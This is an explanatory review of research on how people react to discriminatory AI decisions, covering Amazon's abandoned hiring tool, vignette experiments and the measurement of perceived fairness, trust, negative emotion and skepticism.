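# Public reactions to discriminatory AI decisions: perceived fairness, trust, negative emotion and skepticism

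## What is a discriminatory AI decision, and how are reactions to one studied?

A discriminatory AI decision is an automated decision, or a pattern of them, that disadvantages people because of their race, gender or other social group, or in a way that correlates with it. Researchers studying public reactions ask how fair people find these decisions, how much they trust the system, what negative emotions they feel and how much they doubt the outcome. Many of the experiments use scenarios based on one real case, a hiring tool that Amazon built and then abandoned.

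In 2014, a team at Amazon began work on software that would read job applications and rate each candidate from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on accounts from people familiar with the project. The software learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of which came from men. By 2015, the company had realized that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the models could still screen out women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start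 of 2017.

It is unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Besides being biased, the software often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random.

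Experiments on discriminatory hiring have borrowed the star ratings and bias of Amazon's tool but left out most other details of the case. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on hiring in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. The first describes an invented firm, AeonTech, whose software rates applicants from one to five stars and gives women lower ratings than men. A study of Norwegian technology workers reused the "women's chess club captain" penalty, and another study asked North Americans to imagine the events at Amazon itself. The Norwegian participants read that the program had held "ultimate power" over hiring for two years and had kept talented women out of well-paid jobs, which is much worse than anything Dastin reported. Bigman and colleagues also write that Amazon scrapped its tool amid outrage, but according to Dastin, the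 public first heard of the tool in October 2018, more than a year after the team broke up.

### How an automated decision comes to discriminate

Bigman and colleagues distinguish three ways an AI system can come to discriminate. The simplest is deliberate design, as when a programmer writes the software to give women a lower score. A system can also copy past human decisions and reproduce their bias. Finally, a system that doesn't copy human decisions can still use data skewed by social inequality. Bigman and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that penalizes women because women at the firm tend to leave sooner, when the reason they leave is a sexist workplace or a lack of promotions.

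*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 empirical studies, notes that such bias is often unintended. The review adds that incomplete records or unreliable measurements can cause data to misrepresent a group, and that developers can choose a model that performs fairly on one task but unfairly on another.

Amazon's tool is mainly an example of skewed data. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains that software that looks for résumés resembling those in its training set is all but certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. Women's colleges counted against candidates presumably because few of Amazon's engineers had attended one. Skewed data is hard to separate from copying here, since the makeup of a workforce reflects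 whom managers chose to hire.

How an algorithm comes to discriminate matters in law. The American doctrine of disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, which most real cases of algorithmic discrimination would not meet. The European Union's principle of direct discrimination depends on the grounds for a decision and could cover many more of them. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, but they modeled their own stories on blatant cases, in which an algorithm openly favors historically privileged people over others with similar qualifications. Laypeople seem to have no settled view of how algorithms come to discriminate. When Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people about a biased screening algorithm, participants agreed about equally that it mimicked earlier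 decisions, that it followed its programmers' beliefs and that it made independent decisions.

### Who is judging

A person may judge a discriminatory decision as its target, as a member of the group it favors, or as an outside observer. Psychologists who study injustice make similar distinctions. In *Responses Toward Injustice Shaped by Justice Sensitivity* (Bondü, Holl and colleagues, 2022), 293 adults rated 17 possible responses to 12 unjust scenarios from the perspectives of the victim, observer, beneficiary and perpetrator. When software makes the decision, whoever built or deployed it takes the perpetrator's role, and experiments on public reactions seldom ask participants to imagine themselves in that role.

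In *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) compared how people react when an automated service discriminates against them and when it favors them. They asked 604 people in the United States to think of a friend of another race who matched them in gender, age, education and economic status. The participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated service. In one scenario, about a banking website, half the participants read that they were offered higher interest rates than the friend, and the other half read that the friend was offered the higher rates.

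Readers of the AeonTech story are observers, since none applied for a job there. Even so, female readers share a gender with the victims, and male readers with the people who benefited. Bigman and colleagues recruited only men for one study to see how the group that escapes the discrimination responds.

A person's position and group membership can therefore differ, and the labels used in the literature do not always reflect this. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) used a story about bias against Black job applicants and divided participants into 372 "Advantaged" people, all White, and 344 "Disadvantaged" people. Only 127 of the "Disadvantaged" participants described themselves as Black. Most of the others were Asian or of mixed race, and the story did not mention discrimination against them.

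### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, participants read randomly assigned versions of a short story and then answer the same questions. The experiment on bias against Black applicants is typical.

Lima and colleagues recruited 725 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of a story about a company that uses an algorithm to help screen job applicants. Half the participants first read two paragraphs on the history of racial discrimination in hiring. Within each half, some participants learned nothing about how the algorithm worked, some read that it learns from past human decisions, and the rest read both this and a warning that it will perpetuate any bias in those decisions. Every version ended with an investigation finding that the algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores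 than White applicants with similar qualifications.

Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "The scores determined by the algorithm are fair" on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They answered questions about their own beliefs on racial injustice afterwards, because asking earlier would have made everyone think about the subject before giving their ratings. The researchers excluded nine people who had not followed an instruction or could not say what the story was about, and compared the average ratings of the remaining 716.

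Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. In large enough groups, differences in age, politics and temperament roughly even out, so a gap in average ratings that is too big to be due to chance must come from the words that differed. Only a few words differed in the AeonTech stories. Some participants read that "an AeonTech HR specialist" rated the applicants, and others read that an algorithm did. But even a small change in wording can greatly alter the meaning. Bigman and colleagues point out that an algorithm can process far more applicants than one administrator, so a reader may imagine more victims even though the story doesn't mention them.

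Ordinary surveys record opinions without showing what produced them, but they are still more common than survey experiments in research on attitudes to AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and 12.4 percent on survey experiments.

### The statistics

Researchers call a difference *statistically significant* when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than 5 percent of the time. With enough participants, even a trivial difference will be significant, so significance does not measure the size of a difference.

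Bigman and colleagues usually report the size of an effect as *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings around their average). If readers of one story average 70 points for anger and readers of another average 60, with a standard deviation of 20, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. Bigman and colleagues follow the usual convention that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Even with a medium effect, the two groups overlap a great deal. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a random reader of the first story would be angrier than a random reader of the second about 64 percent of the time. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 105 people per group for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium effect, which helps to explain why samples run to several hundred.

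A *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two ratings move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If people who find a system fairer consistently trust it more, the correlation between fairness and trust is close to 1. A correlation does not show which rating influences the other, or whether something else drives both.

*Cronbach's alpha* applies the same idea to several questions meant to measure one thing. It normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of questions and with the correlations among them. Three questions about anger that correlate at 0.8 give an alpha of about 0.92. However, alpha can also be high because the questions repeat one another. To measure perceived discrimination, Bigman and colleagues averaged responses to three statements, with an alpha of 0.96, but two of the three were that the decision-maker "treated people differently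 according to their gender" and "treated men and women differently".

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, if an apology raises fairness ratings by 10 points after a person's decision and by 2 points after an algorithm's, the interaction is the 8-point difference. If the effects in two groups are opposite, they can cancel out, so a study can find a clear interaction but no average effect.

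*Mediation* is the claim that one variable affects another through a third. Suppose that replacing a manager with an algorithm lowers outrage by 6 points and perceived dislike of women by 10 points. If each point of perceived dislike goes with half a point of outrage, then the drop in perceived dislike accounts for 5 of the 6 points.

The mediation analysis is limited evidence that perceived dislike affects outrage, because the researchers randomly assigned the manager or the algorithm but not the perceived dislike. People who are already outraged may attribute worse motives. Bigman and colleagues concede that mediation offers "only limited support to arguments about causality". They then varied the perceived motive directly by telling some participants that the algorithm's programmers worked for a sexist company and others that they worked for an egalitarian one.

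### What a story cannot show

Participants in a vignette experiment read for a few minutes and answer some questions for a small payment, about two dollars in the experiment on bias against Black applicants and 30 cents in one of the AeonTech studies. They don't lose a real job or loan. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied people whom the algorithm had not affected, and they leave open whether its actual targets would suffer the depression and anxiety that other research has linked to discrimination by people. Kim and colleagues come closer to the experience of a target by asking participants to imagine being one, but participants don't have to pay the interest rate they imagine.

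Researchers also usually tell participants that discrimination occurred. In the AeonTech case, participants learn that an external audit found it before they give their ratings. Lima and colleagues defend this practice in their work on affirmative algorithms because they did not want the results to depend on how well participants could work out for themselves that an algorithm harms one group more than another. This is a sensible way to measure condemnation, but it skips the step of recognizing discrimination, which matters a great deal outside the laboratory. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection and, as Dastin reported, might never know that the employer used software. The ratings therefore measure how people respond once they accept that a decision was discriminatory, but provide little evidence of how many would reach that conclusion unaided.

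Some designs leave more for participants to infer. Kim and colleagues never name race as the cause in their nine scenarios, so readers have to infer it from how closely the friend matches them in other ways. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers gave each participant a decision, told them an algorithm had made it, and showed them a table of the algorithm's error rates by race. In the biased version, the rates were 0.7 percent for White people and 6.4 percent for Asian people, taken from a real computer-vision system. The three experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, with 769 participants in all, used a prototype that recognizes emotions in faces. They tested whether people would realize that unrepresentative training data could make the prototype work better for some races than for others.

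The range of participants is also limited. Starke and colleagues found that 23 of their 39 studies took place in the United States, compared with one each in China and South Korea, so the evidence comes largely from countries with particular histories of discrimination and laws against it. Nearly all of it is also self-reported after the event. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI job interviews, argues that such reports give little insight into how a judgment forms and shifts during the interview. The study combined fairness ratings with implicit measures of attention and sentiment.

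## How are fairness, trust, negative emotion and skepticism measured?

Researchers measure all four reactions mainly with rating scales, and several of the questions come from an experiment that did not involve discrimination. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) studied how people react when software makes decisions that managers used to make. In September 2016, Lee recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of the 321 who responded, 228 remained after Lee removed those who rushed, failed attention checks or were otherwise ineligible. Each participant read one of four stories in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision about a worker or job applicant. The stories were about a factory employee given a machine part to check, a barista called in at a few hours' notice, an applicant for an engineering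 job, and a call-center employee whose performance was under review.

Lee classed assigning and scheduling work as tasks that require "mechanical" skills, and hiring and evaluation as tasks that require "human" skills. For the mechanical tasks, ratings of the manager and the algorithm did not differ significantly. For the human tasks, participants considered the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and expected it to make the worker feel worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, average fairness was 5.78 for a manager's hiring decision and 4.2 for an algorithm's. For evaluation, the averages were 6.11 and 3.39. Many participants said that an algorithm lacks human intuition, and some found it demeaning for a machine to judge a person. Lee expected these opinions from 2016 to change. Speech recognition had also once seemed to require a human, and Lee thought that software might soon assess applicants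 as well as people do.

Participants also had to explain each rating, and their explanations gave reasons that the ratings alone did not show. In the factory story, they rated the manager and the algorithm almost equally fair (6.21 and 5.90) but for different reasons, citing the manager's authority and the algorithm's lack of bias. In the coffee-shop story, they rated both below 4, largely because they objected to the short notice, so these ratings reflected the barista's situation more than who made the decision.

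None of the four stories mentions a disadvantaged group, or even whether the applicant got an interview. Researchers studying discrimination had to adapt Lee's questions or borrow others from research on workplace justice. The table compares the questions in three of their experiments and gives Cronbach's alpha in parentheses for measures that combine several questions.

| | Kim and colleagues | Lima and colleagues (bias against Black applicants) | Bigman and colleagues (AeonTech) |
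|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 7 | −3 to 3 | 0 to 100 |
| Fairness | "How fair or unfair is this outcome for you?" | Distributive: "The scores determined by the algorithm are fair" and a similar statement (0.95). Procedural: "The algorithm's process for determining scores is fair" and a similar statement (0.97). Interpersonal: "The algorithm treats job applicants with respect" and a statement about dignity (0.84) | Two statements about the company's hiring process and two about the result, such as "The decision who to hire was fair" (0.94) |
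| Trust | One question on trusting the system to make "a good-quality decision" | "I would strongly rely on the algorithm to calculate scores" and "I trust the algorithm to determine good-quality scores" (0.95) | None in the first five studies |
| Negative emotion | Three questions based on Lee's (0.93) | None | "I am angry at the algorithm's discriminatory actions", with matching statements for outrage and disgust (0.96) |
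| Skepticism | "This outcome is problematic" and "This outcome is questionable" (0.91) | None | None in the first five studies |

### Fairness

Lee asked how fair the decision was for the worker in the story. Kim and colleagues used the same form of question but asked how fair the decision was "for you", the participant. This change matters most when the software favors the participant. Someone who gets a lower interest rate than a friend may consider the rate fair to themselves but the difference unfair to the friend. A high rating could therefore mean approval of the system or simply satisfaction with a good outcome (outcome favorability). Most participants probably did not answer selfishly, because those whom the software favored gave average ratings between 3.1 and 3.3, below the midpoint of 4. But the wording makes it impossible to tell how many understood the question in each way.

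Lima and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the scores "are fair", without saying for whom. In their separate work on affirmative algorithms, they asked, "How fair is it for job candidates that the algorithm makes recommendations?" A person who objects to automated hiring on principle could answer "very unfair" whatever the algorithm recommends. Lee's hiring story shows that this can happen, since the algorithm got a lower fairness rating there without discriminating against anyone.

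Researchers use the same names for types of fairness to mean different things. According to Starke and colleagues, some computer scientists define procedural fairness narrowly, by which information the algorithm uses, while social scientists usually include factors such as consistency and whether a decision can be reversed. Starke and colleagues describe an algorithm as interpersonally fair if it avoids protected data and respects privacy, but Lima and colleagues ask about respect and dignity. A hiring tool could fit the first description and still seem degrading to applicants.

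Questions about personal treatment are also hard to apply to software. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) adapted a standard set of questions about human decisions to automated ones, such as setting a driver's insurance premium. In preliminary tests, some questions were difficult to interpret, including one on whether people had been able to express their views and feelings. The five statements that participants eventually rated covered the outcome, the process and whether the person understood the decision, but not respectful treatment.

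Researchers can also ask about fairness directly or ask about its components. Lima and colleagues, studying affirmative algorithms, measured procedural fairness by asking whether decisions were consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information and ethical (alpha 0.91). The same decision-maker can rate high on one component and low on another. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaibel and colleagues (2019) in which participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and people higher for personableness. The problem is worse when the algorithm discriminates. An algorithm that penalizes every woman by the same amount is consistent, and asking whether it is "free of bias" nearly amounts to checking that participants remember the scenario, so an average of the two ratings would be hard to interpret.

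The review by Starke and colleagues shows that researchers had not settled on a way to measure perceived fairness by 2021. Of its 39 studies, seven used a single question about fairness, 16 adapted existing scales, and three inferred fairness from which algorithm participants preferred. The reviewers found no validated scale designed for algorithms that covered several dimensions of fairness.

When a measure uses a single question, no other answers offset a careless one, and researchers cannot calculate an alpha. Kim and colleagues reduce the effect of careless answers by averaging each participant's answers over nine scenarios, but this does not resolve the ambiguity of "for you", which recurs in every scenario.

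### Trust

Researchers agree even less about trust. Lee defines it as an attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee's question, which Kim and colleagues adapted, covers only the quality of decisions. Lima and colleagues say trust is less well defined than fairness, and they measure it with two statements that combine expected quality with willingness to rely on the algorithm.

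In their review, Biały and colleagues found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. On average, the word "trust" appears more than 100 times per paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. It can refer to the reliability of a system or to confidence in the institution that runs it. Discrimination can reduce one kind of trust but not the other, as when an applicant stops trusting the screening software but still trusts the employer to replace it.

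*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Many researchers write their own questions and use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare. When the paper appeared, no questionnaire had been validated for AI. Researchers were adapting one designed for automation more than 20 years earlier, and it was unclear whether it measured trust and distrust as one thing or two. Someone who has never heard of a hiring tool may have no trust in it without actively distrusting it, whereas news that it discriminates could create distrust. A low answer to Kim and colleagues' question could reflect either a lack of trust or active distrust.

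Validation has improved since then. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues (2025) validated a 12-item trust scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The discrimination experiments in the table use other questions.

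Few scales have been shown to have *measurement invariance*, which means that a question works the same way for different groups of people. This is especially important for comparing social groups, but *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that researchers do not consistently check for it. Suppose that Black participants take "good-quality scores" to mean unbiased scores, and White participants take it to mean accurate predictions of performance. A gap between their average ratings could then come from the wording rather than from a difference in trust. Researchers cannot run the usual statistical test for measurement invariance on a single question.

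Stated trust also differs from behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which researchers can observe when someone accepts or rejects a system's advice. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Reliance is appropriate if people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and trust ratings do not show whether they do. The paper reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and it finds no consensus on how to calculate this measure.

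Such measures are better suited to people who use AI advice than to people judged by an algorithm, such as job applicants, who have no advice to accept or reject. Lee similarly points out that workers can't refuse a management decision as easily as consumers can ignore a recommendation. The statement "I would strongly rely on the algorithm to calculate scores" therefore makes most sense from the employer's point of view. Observers' agreement with it is a reasonable measure of whether they think the tool is fit for use, but a weaker measure of whether they would want it to judge them.

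Some researchers measure trust with money at stake. In the experiment reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants rated their trust in an AI system and then played a game with it. Each received 100 points, which they could exchange for a cash bonus, and decided how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI chose how much to return. For example, if a participant sent 40 points, the AI received 120, and if it returned 50, the participant ended up with 110. The number of points sent measures trust, since sending more means risking a smaller bonus. However, the risk in this game is that an AI with its own interests won't share its winnings, and willingness to take that risk may have little to do with willingness to let software screen a job application.

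### Negative emotion

Lee measured emotion by asking participants to predict how happy, joyful, proud, disappointed, angry and frustrated a decision would make the worker in a story feel. The finding that algorithms "evoked more negative emotion" in human tasks therefore means that participants expected the worker to feel worse. Lee used stories about other people because people tend to answer more frankly when they are not describing themselves.

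Lee then reversed the three negative ratings and averaged all six (alpha 0.9), so that higher scores meant more positive feeling. This average captures the direction of emotion better than its strength, because a worker who feels nothing and one who feels both proud and frustrated can both score 4. It is therefore a poor test of Lee's prediction that algorithms would provoke *weaker* emotions than managers.

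Kim and colleagues measured only negative emotion. They used three questions based on Lee's, presumably the ones about disappointment, anger and frustration. Their participants imagined using the services themselves.

Bigman and colleagues asked observers about their own anger, outrage and disgust. They made the statements about the "discriminatory actions" because participants might find it odd to be outraged at an algorithm. The three statements had an alpha of 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.89 between them, so participants hardly distinguished disgust from anger. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether moral outrage is distinct from other kinds of anger, but set it aside because they are interested in the emotional response to discrimination.

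The phrase "discriminatory actions" presupposes that the actions were discriminatory. Someone who doubts this can only express that doubt with a low rating, which looks the same as indifference to discrimination. This could affect comparisons between algorithms and people, because participants in the first AeonTech study rated the algorithm's behavior as less discriminatory than the human's.

The items used to measure "moral outrage" also vary within the same set of studies. In the Norwegian study and several replications, Bigman and colleagues used a broader measure, asking participants whether the actions were unjust, immoral and wrong. A participant could calmly agree with all three and get a high outrage score. "Unjust" is a judgment of fairness, so the broader measure combines two reactions that other researchers report separately.

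Participants can interpret the same question differently at different points in a study. In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured anger at "AeonTech's hiring practices" before and after participants learned about the discrimination. They concede that participants may have been reacting first to the use of an algorithm to screen applicants at all, and later to the discrimination.

### Skepticism

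Kim and colleagues call their measure the "tendency to question" the outcome, and connect it with earlier research on whether the public can recognize and doubt biased decisions. Their two statements, that an outcome is "problematic" and that it is "questionable", measure doubt poorly. Someone who has no doubt that a bank's website discriminates would strongly agree that the outcome is problematic. "Questionable" can mean either uncertain or morally dubious.

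The measure's reliability is a clue to which meaning participants had in mind. If the two statements have similar spread, an alpha of 0.91 implies a correlation of about 0.83, so people who agreed with one usually agreed about as strongly with the other. The score therefore mostly reflects what the two words have in common, which is probably disapproval, since "problematic" has little to do with uncertainty.

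A measure of doubt would need at least one statement that someone sure the decision was wrong would reject, such as "I would need more information to judge this decision". It would also help to specify what people doubt, because an applicant may doubt that the software assessed them accurately, that the company described the process honestly, or that race played no part. Until researchers ask such questions, it is safer to interpret a high "tendency to question" as a sign that people object to the outcome.

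### Are they separate reactions?

Measuring fairness and trust separately adds little if people who rate an algorithm as unfair nearly always distrust it too. Lima and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this because they published the correlations among all their main ratings. The table below gives those correlations and two figures calculated from them.

| Pair of ratings | Correlation | Shared variance | Correlation corrected for measurement error |
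|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive and procedural fairness | 0.88 | 77% | 0.91 |
| Distributive fairness and trust | 0.83 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Procedural fairness and trust | 0.83 | 68% | 0.86 |
| Distributive and interpersonal fairness | 0.69 | 47% | 0.76 |
| Interpersonal fairness and trust | 0.69 | 47% | 0.77 |
| Procedural and interpersonal fairness | 0.66 | 43% | 0.73 |

*Shared variance* is the square of the correlation. For distributive and procedural fairness, it is 0.877 × 0.877, or about 0.77. This means that how fair participants found the process accounts for 77 percent of the variation in how fair they found the outcome. The remaining 23 percent includes random error as well as any real difference between the two.

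Careless or inconsistent answers make correlations look weaker than they are. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas, which here gives 0.877 / √(0.954 × 0.966), or about 0.91. Participants therefore hardly distinguished a fair outcome from a fair process. They may have had too little information to do so. A third of the story versions did not explain how the algorithm worked, and the rest said only that it learned from past human decisions and, in some cases, that it would repeat the biases in them.

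Interpersonal fairness correlates less strongly with the other measures, partly because its alpha is lower. But even the corrected correlations, at 0.73 to 0.77, are clearly lower than the others. People may regard respect as a separate matter. The wording may also contribute, because all four statements about outcome and process contain the word "fair" and neither statement about respect and dignity does. But wording can't fully explain the gap, because the trust statements don't contain "fair" either, and they correlate with both outcome and process at about 0.83.

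Lee's participants seemed to base some judgments on others, which may help explain why fairness and trust go together. About half of those who read that a manager called in the barista at short notice considered this unfair, and for that reason did not trust the manager to decide well next time. Some of those who expected the call-center employee to feel bad said this was because an algorithm could not evaluate people fairly or reliably.

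Lima and colleagues did not measure negative emotion or skepticism, but Kim and colleagues' nine scenarios suggest that both are higher when fairness and trust are lower. The three scenarios with the lowest fairness and trust, on insurance premiums, salaries and interest rates, had the highest negative emotion and tendency to question, and the three with the highest fairness and trust had the lowest. Ratings of how likely each outcome was in everyday life followed a different pattern, so participants were not simply giving similar answers to every question.

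These measures may not always overlap. Starke and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues in which fairness increased trust, but also a study by Kasinidou and colleagues (2021) that found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust. Even strongly correlated measures can respond differently to an experiment. In one AeonTech study, participants attributed less prejudice to the algorithm than to the human but did not rate its hiring as significantly more or less fair.

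When a study finds matching significant effects on fairness, trust, emotion and skepticism, the results are better evidence of one general disapproval, measured in four ways, than of four separate effects, unless researchers show that the reactions diverge. Chance alone would make all four results significant about six times in a million if the measures were unrelated (0.05⁴), but one time in 20 if they were really the same measure. With correlations like those Lima and colleagues report, the probability lies between these figures and is far higher than the first.

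### Measures of perceived bias and formal fairness

Some researchers ask about bias directly instead of inferring it from ratings of fairness. Bigman and colleagues measured prejudiced motivation with four statements: that the algorithm or person "is sexist", "is prejudiced", "dislikes women" and does not want to hire women for high-skilled jobs (alpha 0.91). Disliking someone requires a mind, but people may call software "sexist" just because its results are. That might explain why participants in the first study gave the algorithm an average of 54 out of 100, which would be surprisingly high if they all took the statements to be about feelings.

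*Skin-Deep Bias* measured whether people felt that an AI interviewer had discriminated against them personally. Participants responded to four statements about whether their own ethnicity or gender had influenced the outcome and how the interviewer treated them. The alpha was 0.72, lower than for most of the scales above, but this is not necessarily a weakness. A person can reasonably believe that ethnicity mattered and gender did not, and a scale that covers both will have a lower alpha than one that repeats the same question. The study also measured procedural fairness with seven items and distributive fairness with four, which makes it more likely to distinguish the two than if it had used two items for each.

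In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) developed a scale of perceived bias for people who use chatbots for emotional support. They cite a review of 15 studies of bias in which only two defined their terms and none used a validated measure of how users experience bias. Their scale covers whether the chatbot makes prejudiced assumptions about a user's culture, religion, gender or sexual orientation, pushes a single view of well-being, or fails to admit its limitations. Twenty experts reviewed the questions, and 1,343 users in seven countries answered them. The researchers used half of the sample to find out which questions belonged together and the other half to check the result.

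They also tested whether perceived bias was distinct from trust, using a statistic that estimates how closely two scales would correlate without measurement error. They took values up to 0.85 as evidence that two scales measure different things, and the value for perceived bias and trust was 0.72. For scales with two questions each, this statistic is essentially the corrected correlation in the table above. In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, distributive fairness, procedural fairness and trust would not count as distinct from one another by this standard, but interpersonal fairness would.

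The new scale would need changes before anyone could use it for hiring or lending, where a "single view of well-being" is irrelevant. The sample also included only current users, so it left out anyone who had given up on chatbots because they seemed biased.

None of these scales shows how perceptions relate to the statistical criteria that computer scientists use. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, are developing a framework to connect the two. They note that distributive fairness resembles *demographic parity*, which requires an algorithm to give favorable outcomes to different groups at the same rate. Formal criteria address respectful treatment, explanations and the right to contest a decision much less. Lindermayr and colleagues also suggest that people judge an algorithm by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. If so,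 two people could rate the same system differently even if they agreed about what fairness requires. The project is still theoretical, with interviews and later experiments planned.

Existing vignettes show why such a framework would be useful. The AeonTech story includes no information about whether the women were as well qualified as the men, whereas the story about Black applicants specifies similar qualifications. The first suggests a breach of demographic parity, and the second a breach of the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. If fairness ratings differed between the two experiments, the reason could be the kind of unfairness in the story, the group it harmed or the wording of the questions.

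## Do people notice when an algorithm discriminates?

When researchers don't point out discrimination, usually fewer than half of people notice it. Most experiments on public reactions tell participants about it. Otherwise, a low average outrage score could mean either that participants tolerated the discrimination or that many of them didn't notice it.

Outside the laboratory, people may notice discrimination less often when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people recognize discrimination by a manager, and 40 recognize the same discrimination by an algorithm. Even if everyone who recognizes it is equally angry, a third fewer people will be angry about the algorithm. An experiment that told all 100 people about the discrimination would show no difference in anger.

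### Why the same disparity looks less biased

When a firm promotes fewer women than men, observers have to decide whether bias explains the difference. *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people are less likely to see bias behind a gender or racial disparity when an algorithm made the decisions than when a person did.

They attribute this to a belief that algorithms "decontextualize" decisions by applying the same fixed rules to everyone. On this view, a manager might reject a woman because she is a woman, but software would treat her like any other applicant. Software does apply its rules consistently, but a consistent rule can still discriminate, as Amazon's tool did.

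Members of stigmatized groups also saw less bias in the algorithm's decisions. People who rule out bias may explain the disparity by assuming that the women were worse candidates. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that believing algorithms are neutral led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes.

In seven studies, Jago and Laurin (2022) also found that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans. Their paper, *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, gives a different reason for this assumption: people expect algorithms to be more accurate and less emotional. The two explanations suggest different ways to correct the assumption. News that an algorithm makes many mistakes should weaken the belief that it is accurate, but someone could still think it makes the same mistakes about everyone.

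The assumption also affects whether people want a human or an algorithm to judge them. Jago and Laurin's participants were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination. In three studies with 1,107 participants, Pethig and Kroenung found that women chose an algorithm more often when the alternative was a male evaluator. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey with a similar result. Among respondents who considered racial discrimination in hiring and performance reviews a problem, 54 percent expected AI to make things fairer and 13 percent expected it to make things worse.

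Teaching people how algorithms learn has had mixed results. Jago and Laurin told some participants that algorithms train on human judgments, and according to Choi and Chao, these participants no longer preferred an algorithm to a person. In Choi and Chao's own research, people who received an unfavorable decision considered AI fairer than a human, but a reminder that AI can be biased narrowed the gap. Lima and colleagues, however, explained to some participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions, and this made no difference to their ratings. Knowing where bias comes from can make people suspect discrimination, but Lima and colleagues then told all participants that an investigation had confirmed it, which is probably why the explanation had no effect.

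People do not always see algorithms as less biased than humans. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions with about 640 participants, people rated decisions by algorithms and humans as about equally unbiased. The published figures imply a d of 0.09. The outcome of the decision had a larger effect, with successful decisions rated as less biased than unsuccessful ones. The paper prints the averages for this comparison as 1.07 and −1.07, but its test statistic fits 0.107 and −0.107, which give a d of about 0.28. The experiment varied the decision-maker, the outcome and the scenario, but unlike Bonezzi and Ostinelli's research, it gave participants no disparity between groups to explain.

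### Evidence that people overlook

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar showed participants the faces that had supposedly trained their emotion-recognition prototype. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only White faces in both categories. The researchers then asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most participants across the three experiments noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*.

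To recognize the problem in the first experiment, participants had to notice that race and emotion were correlated and realize that software trained on such images might treat race as a sign of emotion. The question about equal treatment doesn't distinguish people who missed the pattern from people who saw it and thought it harmless.

Participants judged the prototype mainly by its results and began to perceive bias when it classified White faces well but misread Black faces. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Penn State also described earlier research in which people trusted a system more when its training images had high-quality labels, and some aspects of that trust stayed high even after the system showed signs of bias.

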